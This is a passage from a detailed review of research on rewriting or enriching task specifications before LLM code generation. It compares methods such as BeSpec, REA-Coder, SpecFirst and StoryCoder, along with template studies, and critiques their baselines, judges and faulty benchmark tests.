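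The controls were also weak. Both methods compare programs only on the public inputs, so they cannot distinguish programs that differ only on other inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports an average of just 1.7 example tests for each of the dataset's 165 test problems. In Xu and colleagues' description, neither method uses the examples' expected outputs, whereas BeSpec rejects every program that gets one wrong. The original *CodeT* used tests written by a model, and AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's contest-programming system, filtered its programs with the examples before grouping them by behavior.

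A better control would generate 20 programs from the original description, reject those that fail an example, and vote on the rest using extra inputs written by the model. It would probably score higher than either method here, so less of the gain could be attributed to specification repair.

Xu and colleagues suggest that voting does worse because many programs can share one misinterpretation, which can then win the vote. This happened in 10 of the 120 audited runs. The explanation fits the larger gaps with the two open models, but BeSpec's better use of the examples could also produce those gaps.

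### What goes wrong after rewriting

Xu and colleagues also classified the remaining failures by cause. For each model, they excluded the problems that all ten methods solved. For each remaining failure of BeSpec, Specine and SpecFix, they gave gpt-5-mini the description, the rewritten specification, the submitted program and the failing tests, and had it choose one cause.

A "weak specification" omits or misstates something the original description requires. In an "adherence" failure, the rewritten specification states the needed behavior but the program doesn't follow it. A small "other" category covers cases such as model responses that the software couldn't parse.

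| Method | Failures | Weak specification | Other causes, mostly adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeSpec | 1,063 | 37 (3.5%) | 1,026 |
| Specine | 1,252 | 143 (11.4%) | 1,109 |
| SpecFix | 1,336 | 96 (7.2%) | 1,240 |

Most of BeSpec's remaining failures were algorithm or logic errors, crashes, and timeouts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the specification is no longer the main obstacle on these problems and that further progress requires better implementations.

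BeSpec had 59 fewer weak-specification failures than SpecFix and 214 fewer failures of other kinds. Clearer specifications can't directly account for those 214, because the judge found no defect in the specification. BeSpec more likely avoided them by choosing better programs. Compared with Specine, BeSpec had 106 fewer weak-specification failures and 83 fewer of other kinds, so better specifications may explain more of its lead over Specine.

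To validate the judge, one of the researchers labeled 100 failures without seeing its answers. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, which is usually considered substantial. But weak specifications are so rare that a few errors would change the count a lot. If the judge overlooked a weak specification in 5% of BeSpec's other 1,026 failures, the true count would be about 88 instead of 37. The judge was also one of the three models under test, so it may misread a description in the same way as the model whose program it is judging.

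These figures don't show how often models misread the original specifications, because they cover only failures that remain after rewriting and leave out any misreadings that rewriting corrected. The remaining cases are also unusually hard, since 80% of them are among the 854 combinations of problem and model, out of 2,631, in which none of the ten methods succeeded. Many of those are probably beyond the model however the specification is worded. Finding the original share of misreadings would require classifying the failures of the plain prompt.

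The adherence category also contains misreadings. Its nine subtypes include programs that ignore a stated limit or condition and programs that compute the wrong target. Suppose the rewritten specification asks for descending order, but the model misreads the word and its program sorts in ascending order. The judge should record an adherence failure, even though the cause is misperception.

An ambiguity in the original description can also fall outside the weak-specification category, because the judge compares the rewritten specification with that description. If the rewritten specification for the erase game also didn't mention positions, it wouldn't be missing anything the original states. The failure wouldn't fit the definition of adherence either, because neither text gives the rule that the program needs. There is also no category for faulty tests, so the judge has to attribute a correct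 program's failure to something else.

### Why the same programs score 88% and 37%

BeSpec's score on APPS depends heavily on which tests are used. With gpt-5-mini, its programs had a Pass@1 of 88.0% on the original private tests and 37.3% on the extended set, APPS-Eval. Every other method had a similar drop. Either the original tests miss many mistakes, or the added tests reject many correct programs.

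The original tests are weak. *AlphaCode* manually checked one model-written program that had passed the tests for each of 50 APPS problems, and found that 60% of the programs were wrong. The rate is probably lower for gpt-5-mini, because *AlphaCode* drew 10,000 programs per problem from a much weaker model, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass.

Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) created the added tests for *CodeScore*, raising the average number per problem from 13 to 181. They inferred the type of input from the existing tests, generated more inputs to fit the type and the task, and ran a correct program to get the expected outputs. They don't describe separately checking that the inputs obey all the limits in the description, or allowing for problems with several right answers. They used the tests to train a model that estimates what share of tests a program passes, and a few bad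 tests do little harm to such estimates. But Pass@1 requires a program to pass every test, so a single bad one can make a problem impossible. If one test in 200 were bad, at random, only about 40% of problems with 181 tests would have no bad tests (0.995^181).

Automatically extended benchmarks often contain both kinds of bad test. Suppose a program must put tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. Many orders are usually right, but a test that stores only one rejects the others. An input in which two tasks depend on each other has no right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct human submissions.

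CodeContests at least required 30 correct programs to give the same output on each added test. Other projects check the test inputs directly. According to the *EvalPlus Poster*, HumanEval+ uses conditions written in code to filter out invalid inputs. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that creates contest problems, uses a validator for the same purpose, so that correct programs don't fail on malformed data.

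The scores suggest that many of the added APPS tests are faulty. Pass@1 on APPS-Eval is between 37% and 44% of Pass@1 on APPS for every method and model in the retest, from qwen3-coder with a plain prompt (13.7% against 35.0%) to BeSpec with gpt-5-mini. The ratio is nearly the same for Tian and Chen's older models. Normally, better programs should lose a smaller share of their score, because they should handle unusual inputs better. A nearly uniform drop would instead be expected if more than half of the problems had become impossible for every method and model.

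*AlphaCode* estimates that the original tests in CodeContests were about as weak as those in APPS, with 62% of the checked programs wrong. Yet adding about 190 tests per problem, with the check by 30 programs, lowered BeSpec's score with gpt-5-mini only from 78.8% to 72.1%. If weak original tests explained the drop on APPS, the drop on CodeContests should have been much larger.

The true score on APPS is therefore probably well above 37.3% and somewhat below 88.0%. Xu and colleagues take BeSpec's lead on both versions as a sign that it improves the programs rather than fitting particular tests. With gpt-5-mini, though, the lead on APPS-Eval is one percentage point, or three problems out of 300. A failure on APPS-Eval is poor evidence of a misreading until someone has checked the test. APPS-Eval includes an average of 13 reference programs per problem, and running them on the added tests would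 reveal many of the bad tests.

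## Rewriting the specification before any code is written

Specine, SpecFix and BeSpec all run programs before they change a specification, so they can work from a failed test or a disagreement between programs. A method that rewrites the specification before any code exists has neither, so it has to improve the text in some general way or find the misreading by other means. But a developer can use it on a request that has no tests.

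Such a rewrite is also easier to evaluate, because if one rewrite leads to one program, the score can't benefit from choosing among many attempts. The score can still benefit from extra thinking. BeSpec's restructuring-only variant, for example, scored about the same as a written plan.

### Supplying what the text leaves out

The largest improvement came from a rewrite that adds information. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) added the same 267 words to the start of 50 programming tasks from finance, health care and insurance. This text lists rules that an experienced engineer in these fields would take for granted. Under these rules, programs must store money as exact decimals or whole cents, because ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent an amount like 0.10 exactly. Every timestamp must include a time zone, and a payment request that arrives twice must charge the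 customer only once.

The tasks generally don't mention these rules. For example, one task requires a refund calculation but doesn't specify how to store the amounts. When a program breaks a rule that the task omits, the fault is underspecification rather than misreading.

Five models each wrote one program per task with the rules and one without. Dhuri published the hypotheses and the analysis plan in advance and never replaced a disappointing output. Automatic checkers then looked for nine kinds of defect. Only some kinds are relevant to each task, which gives 106 checks per model in each condition. These are the shares of checks that found a defect:

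| Model | Task alone | With the rules | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 8.5% | −33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.7% | 5.7% | −32.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.3% | 1.9% | −26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 1.9% | −18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3% | 3.8% | −7.5 |

Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the checkers, so the checkers look for exactly what the rules forbid. But Bandit, an existing security scanner, also found fewer serious issues in code generated with the rules (11) than in code generated without them (53).

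The study did not test whether the programs performed their tasks correctly. It also had no control with neutral text of the same length. Dhuri argues that a longer prompt alone would not lead a model to switch to decimal arithmetic. That is plausible, but longer reasoning about a refund might lead a model to make the switch, because money needs exact amounts.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took the missing information from a working program instead. Its benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 command-line tools. For each one, an agent gets the documentation and a copy of the tool that it can run but not look inside, and must write a program that behaves the same way. In the control condition, one agent explores the tool and writes the code in a single session. With SpecFirst, one agent only runs the tool and writes a specification of its options, output formats, errors and unusual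 cases. A second agent then writes the program using the specification, the documentation and the tool.

The scores are average pass ratios, since even GPT-5.5 reproduced only one of the 200 tools completely in the control condition:

| Model | One agent | Specification first | Gain in points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 | 130% |
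| Qwen3.6 35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 | 51% |

The single agent could also run the tool, so it could have found the same information, but it explored less and sometimes lost track of what it had found. While rebuilding gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 saw the full list of function groups on its fourth turn. It never mentioned six of them again and left them out of the program, which failed 126 tests as a result. A written specification could well prevent this kind of omission.

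Chen, Chang and colleagues argue that a bigger budget would not have helped the single agent, because it always stopped on its own long before its limit of 1,000 turns. But this shows only that the agent didn't use the budget when left to itself. The study didn't test a second agent told to keep exploring and improve the first one's program, which would also have used more computation.

The format of the specification mattered less than having one. On 50 of the tools, GPT-5.4 mini scored 55.9% without a specification, 60.7% with a free-form one, 61.7% with formal requirements and scenarios, and 62.6% with six fixed headings. (The sample can't be typical, since the same model scored only 39.1% without a specification on the full benchmark.)

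### Quizzing the model before it codes

Li and colleagues objected that Specine and μFiX never verify that a model has understood its task, so they built REA-Coder to check this directly. The model writes up to 20 questions about the specification, with reference answers, and then answers the questions. Where an answer differs from the reference, REA-Coder adds an explanation to the original specification before the model writes a program.

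Li and colleagues report a separate score for this first program, which the model writes before seeing any test results. The table shows the average Pass@1 over APPS, xCodeEval, LiveCodeBench and two versions of CodeContests. The middle column shows the better of two methods that have the model reason about the unchanged specification before coding.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | After the quiz |
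|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.6% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.9% | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.9% | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0% | 68.9% | 74.9% |

The first program written after the quiz outscored the one from the plain prompt in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.6 points. For three of the four models, reasoning alone produced at least half of this gain. Programs written after the quiz still scored 5 to 9 points higher than those from the reasoning methods, so the quiz seems to add something beyond reasoning.

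The gains for Qwen3-Coder are probably inflated. Li and colleagues measured a plain-prompt score of only 16.0% on APPS, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 35.0% for what appears to be the same model on 300 APPS problems. Harder problems or stricter tests are unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-5-mini scored higher in Li and colleagues' test than in Xu and colleagues' test. Another problem, such as badly formatted answers, may have lowered Qwen3-Coder's baseline.

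It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from corrected misreadings, because REA-Coder can add hints about the solution. One APPS problem gives two numbers, a and b, and says to subtract 2b from a until a is less than 2b, then do the same with the roles reversed, and so on. Qwen3-Coder's program left out the outer loop that repeats these two steps, which the text requires. But it also subtracted one step at a time, as the text describes, which is too slow. If a is a billion and b is 1, this takes half a billion subtractions, while taking the remainder of a divided by 2b gives the same result in one step. REA-Coder added the advice to "use the Euclidean algorithm", which is a solution method rather than a requirement.

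In another problem, the program must decide whether someone can cut a square grid into two symmetric halves without touching a marked cell. The model got the 2 × 2 grid wrong. The answer there is always no, because any such cut passes through the center, which all four cells touch. The quiz exposed the mistake before the model wrote any code, and REA-Coder added the special case and an equivalent condition for larger grids. The special case corrects a misunderstanding, but the condition for larger grids comes close to giving the answer.

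Like model-written tests, the quiz can also miss a consistent misreading, because the same model writes the reference answers.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small study in which two strong coding assistants wrote ten kinds of simple function. They succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote the code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about unusual cases first. On easy tasks, then, the entire benefit of writing a specification may come from the thinking it requires.

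### Retelling the problem as a story

*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) has models turn programming problems into stories. The model first picks one of eight types of algorithm and a genre, then retells the task, its limits and its examples within one plot. Gemini 2.5 Flash most often chose "Fantasy Adventure", and Claude 3.5 Haiku most often chose "Mathematical Mystery". The story is meant to preserve the problem's information, but the chosen algorithm shapes the plot and can hint at the solution.

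The paper reports that 11 models had an average relative gain of 18.7% in Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs is correct. In percentage points, the average gains were 6.8 on HumanEval, 5.6 on LiveCodeBench and 9.1 on a set of Codeforces problems.

Variety helps on pass@10, and the control had little of it, since all ten of its programs came from the same text at a temperature of 0.2. For the eight open models on HumanEval, going from five to ten attempts raised the control's average score only from 80.7% to 81.3%. StoryCoder's ten programs came from five different stories written at a temperature of 1.0, and half of the prompts also included the original problem. With one to four attempts, the stories brought no consistent gain. They may therefore be useful for generating varied programs to choose from, but there is little reason to use one for a single program.

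Varied wording explains only part of the gain. When Jang and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases, the open models improved by an average of 1 to 3 points on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 9 points with stories. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the stories for these models, so they also benefited from a stronger model's interpretation. When Gemma 2 27B wrote the stories, the gains on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces were about half as large. Stories made by combining parts of different plots also produced better results than the original problems, so a coherent plot can't be the main reason the method works.

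A rewrite can also lose or distort information. With five attempts on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1% when given the original problems and 57.1% when given only the stories. On Codeforces, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 44.6% to 32.5%. Including the original text with the story raised the scores to 75.2% for Llama and 48.7% for Claude. Keeping the original is therefore a sensible precaution, although a few models did better without it.

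The benefit nearly disappeared for newer models. Given five attempts at each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved one more problem with stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more and GPT-5.4 mini solved four more.

Rewriting also worked poorly in hardware design. *VeriInteresting* (2026) tested several ways of prompting models to write Verilog and found that rewriting the specification first was the "most brittle". It lowered pass@1 for many models, including strong reasoning models and models specialized in Verilog.

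### A correct contract that lowered the score

The strongest evidence against rewriting in advance comes from *Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026), which studies programs in Strudel, a language for writing music in a web browser. A request might specify 120 beats per minute, a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle (Strudel's basic unit of time), and four bass notes per cycle within a certain range. Software can check the tempo, timing, pitch and number of notes exactly, although whether the music is any good is a matter of taste.

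Ding wrote these requirements as a contract, a structured list with fixed fields. In each of three conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each wrote three programs for every one of 200 requests, for a total of 2,400 first attempts per condition.

| What the model received | Programs meeting every requirement | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 23.17% | |
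| The request and a correct contract | 18.67% | −4.50 (−6.71 to −2.29) |
| The request and an automatically extracted contract | 17.54% | −5.63 (−7.83 to −3.42) |

The requests already stated every requirement, so the correct contract added no information about the task. It also contained no mistakes, so rewriting errors can't explain the 4.5-point loss. The experiment shows that, for these models and requests, a correct, structured restatement can lower performance.

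Errors in the contract seem to have mattered little. Only 46 of the 600 extracted contracts had the same meaning as the correct ones. But using the extracted contracts lowered success by just 1.1 points more than using the correct ones, and that difference could be due to chance. The models may have relied mostly on the original request, or many of the errors may not have affected the program.

Ding's explanation is that a model given both versions has to reconcile them and then translate the contract's units, labels and time ranges into Strudel's very short code. The results for individual requirements fit this account. With the correct contract, programs met the tempo requirement 15.6 points less often, but met the timing requirement 8.8 points more often and the pitch requirement 4.1 points more often.

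Tempo requirements could easily be mistranslated. The contract has separate fields for the beat, the cycle and the number of beats per cycle. With four beats per cycle, 120 beats per minute is 30 cycles per minute, so a model that confused beats with cycles would make the music four times too fast.

Ding came up with this explanation after seeing the results and says testing it would require varying the contract's length, order and format. The harm also depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 11.8 points with the correct contract, while GLM-5.2 gained 0.2.

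### Using the contract after a failure

Ding also used contracts to repair programs that had already failed. Suppose a program plays every kick drum an eighth of a cycle late. Generic feedback indicates only that the program doesn't satisfy the request. Localized feedback identifies the broken requirement, the error (the first kick starts at 1/8 when it should start at 0 or 1/4), and the code that caused the delay. It also lists the requirements the program already meets, so that the model doesn't break them.

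On 600 failed programs, with three attempts to repair each one, GLM-5.2 fixed 5.2% with generic feedback and 16.0% with localized feedback. DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 4.3% with generic feedback and 19.2% with localized feedback. Both methods had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

Ding concludes that structure becomes useful when running the program turns it into evidence. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of timing. Before the first attempt, Ding compared a contract with no contract. After a failure, Ding compared detailed feedback with vague feedback, and the detailed feedback included facts about the program that no request could contain. A cleaner test would give the model the contract after its first attempt failed, without any results from running its program.

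It is also unclear which part of the localized feedback helps. In a separate experiment on 600 programs with a deliberately inserted fault, Ding removed the example of a wrong note or beat, the location in the code, or both. Models repaired 85.0% of the programs when the feedback included neither and 84.2% when it included both.

REA-Coder can also correct the specification after a failure, which allows another comparison. If a program fails a public test, REA-Coder hides phrases in the specification and has the model fill them in from its code. A wrong phrase indicates that the code doesn't match the specification. In one problem, the program had to print the number of bonds between atoms 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The model reversed the last two, an error that was missed by the quiz but found by hiding phrases. The specification had stated the order, so the model seems to have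 misread it.

Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the results were:

| Version of REA-Coder | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.6% |
| Quiz only, first program | 58.2% |
| Hidden phrases after failures, no quiz | 63.2% |
| Both | 66.6% |

Adding the quiz to the later check gains only 3.3 points, so the two must fix many of the same problems. The table doesn't prove that correcting the text works better after a failure, because the last two versions could make up to ten attempts and used public tests to decide when to stop.

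### Redundancy, model strength and task size

Redundancy is the most plausible reason some of these rewrites help and others do harm. Dhuri's rules and SpecFirst's observations gave the model information it might not otherwise have had or looked for, while Ding's contract repeated the request. In Dhuri's study, the text of two tasks already drew attention to time zones, and the checkers found no defects in the programs for those tasks, with or without the added rules. The comparison covers only ten programs per condition, however, and Dhuri notes that some of the other date and time tasks also mention time zones.

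No study varied redundancy alone. Dhuri and Ding used different languages, mostly different models, and different measures of success. Researchers could test the effect of redundancy directly in Ding's setup by removing requirements from the music requests one at a time and leaving the contract unchanged. If redundancy causes the harm, the contract should start to help as the request becomes less complete.

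The evidence is mixed for the common belief that weaker models benefit more. In Dhuri's study, the models with the most defects improved the most, partly because they had more defects to remove. The rules eliminated 93% of the defects for Qwen3.8, 80% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an order that doesn't match their starting scores. With REA-Coder's quiz, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest starting score but gained nearly as much as DeepSeek. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the SpecFirst experiment, had the second-largest gain.

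Task size has no consistent effect on how much a specification helps. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 gained 9.2 points from a specification on the hard tools and 5.2 on the easy ones. The other three models gained more on the easy tools. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, gained 7.7 points on easy tools and 0.9 on hard ones. A specification may help with a large program only if the model can carry it out, but this is a guess, because each group has fewer than 30 tools.

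Chen, Chang and colleagues also examined 50 failed tests from SpecFirst by hand, and the results support the same guess. In 26 cases, the specification described the behavior correctly but the program didn't follow it. The specification was too vague in 13 cases, left the behavior out in five and was wrong in two. The other four failures came from the test environment.

On larger tasks, writing the specification and the code in separate steps may also help. The InfoQ study included a banking service with 20 rules. A weak model passed 23.8% of the time, whether it wrote the code directly or wrote a specification and then the code in response to a single prompt. When it wrote the specification first and started the code in a fresh step, it passed 45% of the time. But each condition had only four runs, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18), and the two-step version gave the model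 a second pass at the task. A strong model, already close to a perfect score, gained only about two points.

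## Developers who write out the unstated rules

Dhuri wrote both the tasks and the rules they left out, but a developer with a new request first has to notice that a rule is missing. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested whether a form with the right headings helps. They had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT-4o after filling in a long template, a short one or none at all.

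### What the task text leaves open

One of the two tasks is to suggest meeting times. The function takes the day's calendar events and the meeting's length, and returns a list of valid start times. A valid time must "respect typical working hours" and not conflict with any event. If no time is valid, it returns an empty list.

Suppose the only event runs from 10:00 to 11:00 and the meeting takes an hour. A meeting at 09:00 would end just as the event begins, and the text doesn't specify whether that is a conflict. It also omits the working hours, whether a meeting must finish within them, and whether start times are 15, 30 or 60 minutes apart. The program has to handle each case somehow, so ChatGPT fills in any rule the developer leaves out.

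The other task is to check whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. Its description is even vaguer and leaves out what a request contains and whether two requests can share a resource.

All participants had studied requirements engineering, the practice of working out what software must do, within the previous five years. Onagh and Nayebi assigned them to groups at random, balancing for Python skill and experience with language models. Everyone with the same task received the same text, and each combination of task and template had 12 participants.

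| Group | What participants had to write before prompting ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| No template | nothing |
| Light template | goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints, assumptions |
| Full template | goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, invariants, prohibited behavior, edge cases, tie-breaking rules |

An invariant is a property that must hold on every valid run, such as "no suggested meeting overlaps an event". A tie-breaking rule decides between several valid results, for example by putting the earliest first.

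### Failures with each template

Onagh and Nayebi ran each program on 33 hidden tests and sorted the tests by the kind of mistake they detect. Each percentage is the share of tests of that kind that failed.

| | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Invariant violated | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Constraint omitted | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
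| Unsupported assumption | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Edge case mishandled | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Tie broken wrongly | 8.33% | 0% | 0% |

The full template cut failures by 47.2% and the light one by 8.7%. Even with the full template, the average program failed a third of the tests. Only one of the 72 programs passed all 33 tests, and its author had used the full template.

Differences between the three groups' templates account for 44% of the variation in failures. The comparison gives F(2,69) = 26.77, where F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. A value near 1 would suggest that the templates made no difference. If they made none, a value this high would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

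Onagh and Nayebi's second analysis looks much weaker. They fitted a count model and estimated that the full template multiplies the number of failures by 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.93. The p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.205 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result is no longer significant.

The two analyses differ mainly in how much variation they imply among people in the same group. The group means and the F value imply a standard deviation of about five tests. With 24 people per group, that would put the ratio of failures between roughly 0.43 and 0.65, an interval about a third as wide as the published one. The count model seems to have allowed for far more variation than the participants showed. The correction was also severe, multiplying the p-value by about seven. The weak result is therefore not a strong reason to doubt that the full template helped these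 participants.

Whether it would help on other tasks is much less certain. The F value reflects differences between people, and with only two tasks, adding participants can't show how the effect varies between tasks. GPT-4o is also old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model might fill in more of the rules correctly without help, or ask about them.

### Structure or added information

The rules were missing from the task text, so anyone who filled in the full template properly had to supply them. The experiment therefore shows the value of adding information, which corrects underspecification rather than misreading.

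The light template is closer to a test of structure alone, although participants could still add new rules under "constraints" or "assumptions". Under most of its headings, participants would only reorganize what is already in the task. The reduction of 1.9 failures is small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size.

The full template may also have told participants what the tests would check. Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests on the stated task and on "plausible domain rules", so some tests require details that the text never mentions. They then labeled the tests with categories such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking, which nearly match the headings in the full template. A participant asked for edge cases will think about the kind of input that an edge-case test uses. But the template didn't give the answers, so someone who clearly wrote that the working day ends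 at 18:00 would still fail a test that assumes 17:00.

Filling in a longer form also takes more thought. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole exercise, including the planning, and not the effect of the wording alone. Their study had no group that thought about edge cases without writing a specification, an approach that worked about as well as writing one in the InfoQ study. The results were much the same after controlling for the number, length and type of prompts, so more effort with ChatGPT itself doesn't seem to explain them.

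Participants left many of their written rules out of their prompts. Those with the full template mentioned 60% of their specified elements, compared with 45% for the light template, according to a classifier that agreed with human labels about 75% of the time. People who reused more of their specification had fewer failures (14.06 against 19.46), but this difference was not significant after adjustment.

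### Rules that models don't guess

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often models satisfy a rule that nobody has given them. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+ and removed rules by hand, where Akli and colleagues had used a model. For each problem, a "stated test" checks something the shortened prompt still asks for, and up to three hidden tests check the removed rules. The score for a problem is

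intent violation rate = programs that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one / programs that pass the stated test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Average intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |

One shortened prompt, "Return the unique elements in a list", omits the rule that the output must be in ascending order. Every program that passed the stated test broke this rule. When the same rule was removed from a problem about finding the prime factors of a number, every program still followed it. The usual way of factoring a number finds the smallest factors first, so the programs met the requirement even though it wasn't in the prompt.

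The violation rate depends heavily on which rules the researchers removed. In one problem, the program must sort a list in ascending order if the first and last elements add up to an odd number, and in descending order otherwise. The shortened prompt asks only for a sorted copy. A program that always sorts in ascending order is a sensible answer to that prompt, yet it counts as a violation. The 54.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often generated code disappoints real developers. One person also decided what the intended behavior was throughout.

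Haing and colleagues never gave the models the full prompts, so there is no baseline for how often the same programs would have failed anyway. That failure rate would probably be low, because HumanEval problems are easy for both models.

The results are nearly all-or-nothing. For 45 of the 47 problems that could be scored with Claude, either all the programs that passed the stated test broke a hidden rule or none did. The same was true of 42 of 46 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also always broke a rule on the 25 problems where Claude always did. Generating more programs would therefore have helped very little, but adding one sentence to the specification might have been enough.

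Newer agents can ask for the missing rules. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 incomplete requests based on freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agents could question a simulated client, but only before they started coding. GPT-6 Astra completed the most projects, 67. In a separate run from the same conversation, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. Models that scored higher on these questions also completed more projects (a correlation of 0.89), but a stronger model would probably do better on both even if neither affected the other.

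### Which parts of a specification matter

Onagh and Nayebi also examined which elements of a specification are associated with correct code. For each element, they report an odds ratio, which is the odds of passing a hidden test (passes divided by failures) with that element divided by the odds without it. Functional requirements have the highest ratio at 2.80, followed by invariants and prohibited behavior at 2.62 each, tie-breaking rules at 1.99 and exception handling at 1.48. Acceptance criteria have a ratio of 0.37, so programs had lower odds of passing when the specification included them.

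These are associations, and the group means suggest that they mostly reflect which template a participant received. With the light template, the average program passed 13.33 tests and failed 19.67, odds of 0.68. With the full template, it passed 21.62 and failed 11.38, odds of 1.90. The ratio of the second odds to the first is 2.80, exactly the ratio for functional requirements. Only the full template has a heading for functional requirements, so their ratio appears to be simply the difference between the two templates.

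The odd result for acceptance criteria has the same explanation. Only the light template asks for them, and the inverse of 2.80 is 0.36, almost the reported ratio. Onagh and Nayebi instead suggest that these criteria appear more often in harder specifications. Invariants and prohibited behavior have identical ratios and intervals, as one would expect if the same people filled in both. So the ranking doesn't show which heading a developer should fill in first. Separating the elements' effects would take an experiment that adds or removes them one at a time.

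Evidence from repaired prompts has a different weakness. Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, collected tasks that a model had failed ten times in a row. They showed the model the test errors until it produced a working program, then had it rewrite the prompt so that a fresh attempt could succeed. They analyzed 627 successful rewrites by hand:

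| What the rewrite added or changed | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Details of the algorithm, definitions or formulas | 57% |
| Input and output format | 44% |
| More examples | 24% |
| Conditions the result must meet | 23% |
| Libraries and what to use them for | 19% |
| Exceptions and error messages | 12% |
| Firmer wording, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |
| Conditions the input must meet | 7% |
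| Consistent names for variables | 3% |
| Both branches of a condition spelled out | 1% |

Nearly all the common changes add information, and changes to wording alone are rare. One rewrite defined the Jacobsthal numbers, which the original prompt had only named. A similar definition might have helped CodeGen with the Bell numbers. But the model had the test errors and a working program when it wrote the new prompt, so it could easily describe that program's algorithm even if the description wasn't needed. This may be why algorithmic details top the list. Some additions only supplied details that a test happened to check, such as the exact chart label "Frequency [Hz]".

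Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the amount of detail in problem descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed description of each problem from its solution, and another model condensed it to various lengths. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B solved 28.0% of the problems with no description beyond the function's name and inputs, 79.9% with up to 50 words and 86.0% with up to 100. The full description did no better than the 100-word version. On a harder set of parallel programming problems, the model scored 66.7% with the original text and 96.7% with the full description.

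The longer descriptions more often included input and output formats, edge cases and a breakdown into steps. Zi and colleagues suggest that these elements cause the gains, but they didn't test them separately, and almost any element will appear more often in a longer text. A breakdown into steps also solves part of the problem for the model.

The clearest comparison of added information with rewording comes from *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's tests and described the function in words, and a version of Codex then wrote the code. For each task, experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or "clues", that a prompt needed. In a task about a shopping bill, for example, one clue was to round the total to two decimal places. A student's last prompt succeeded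 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, which widens this gap somewhat. But Lucchetti and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced technical terms across the prompts and had two Llama models write the code again. Correcting the students' vocabulary did not reliably improve success. Some wrong terms did reduce it, such as "print" for "return" or "set" for "list", because both change what the prompt asks for.

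### After a new requirement

Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement to each task in the second half of their experiment. Friday meetings could no longer start after 15:00, and the resource checker had to leave at least one resource unused. Everyone revised their code, but participants with a template updated their specification first.

The paper concludes that full specifications made the damage from such a change more frequent but less severe. Only eight of the 72 programs failed a test they had previously passed, which is too few to support either conclusion. Four of the eight were written with the full template, two with the light template and two without a template. Judging by the averages, the four full-template programs and the two written without a template each failed about one such test. The full template's damage looks less severe only in comparison with the light template, whose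 two programs failed about nine between them.

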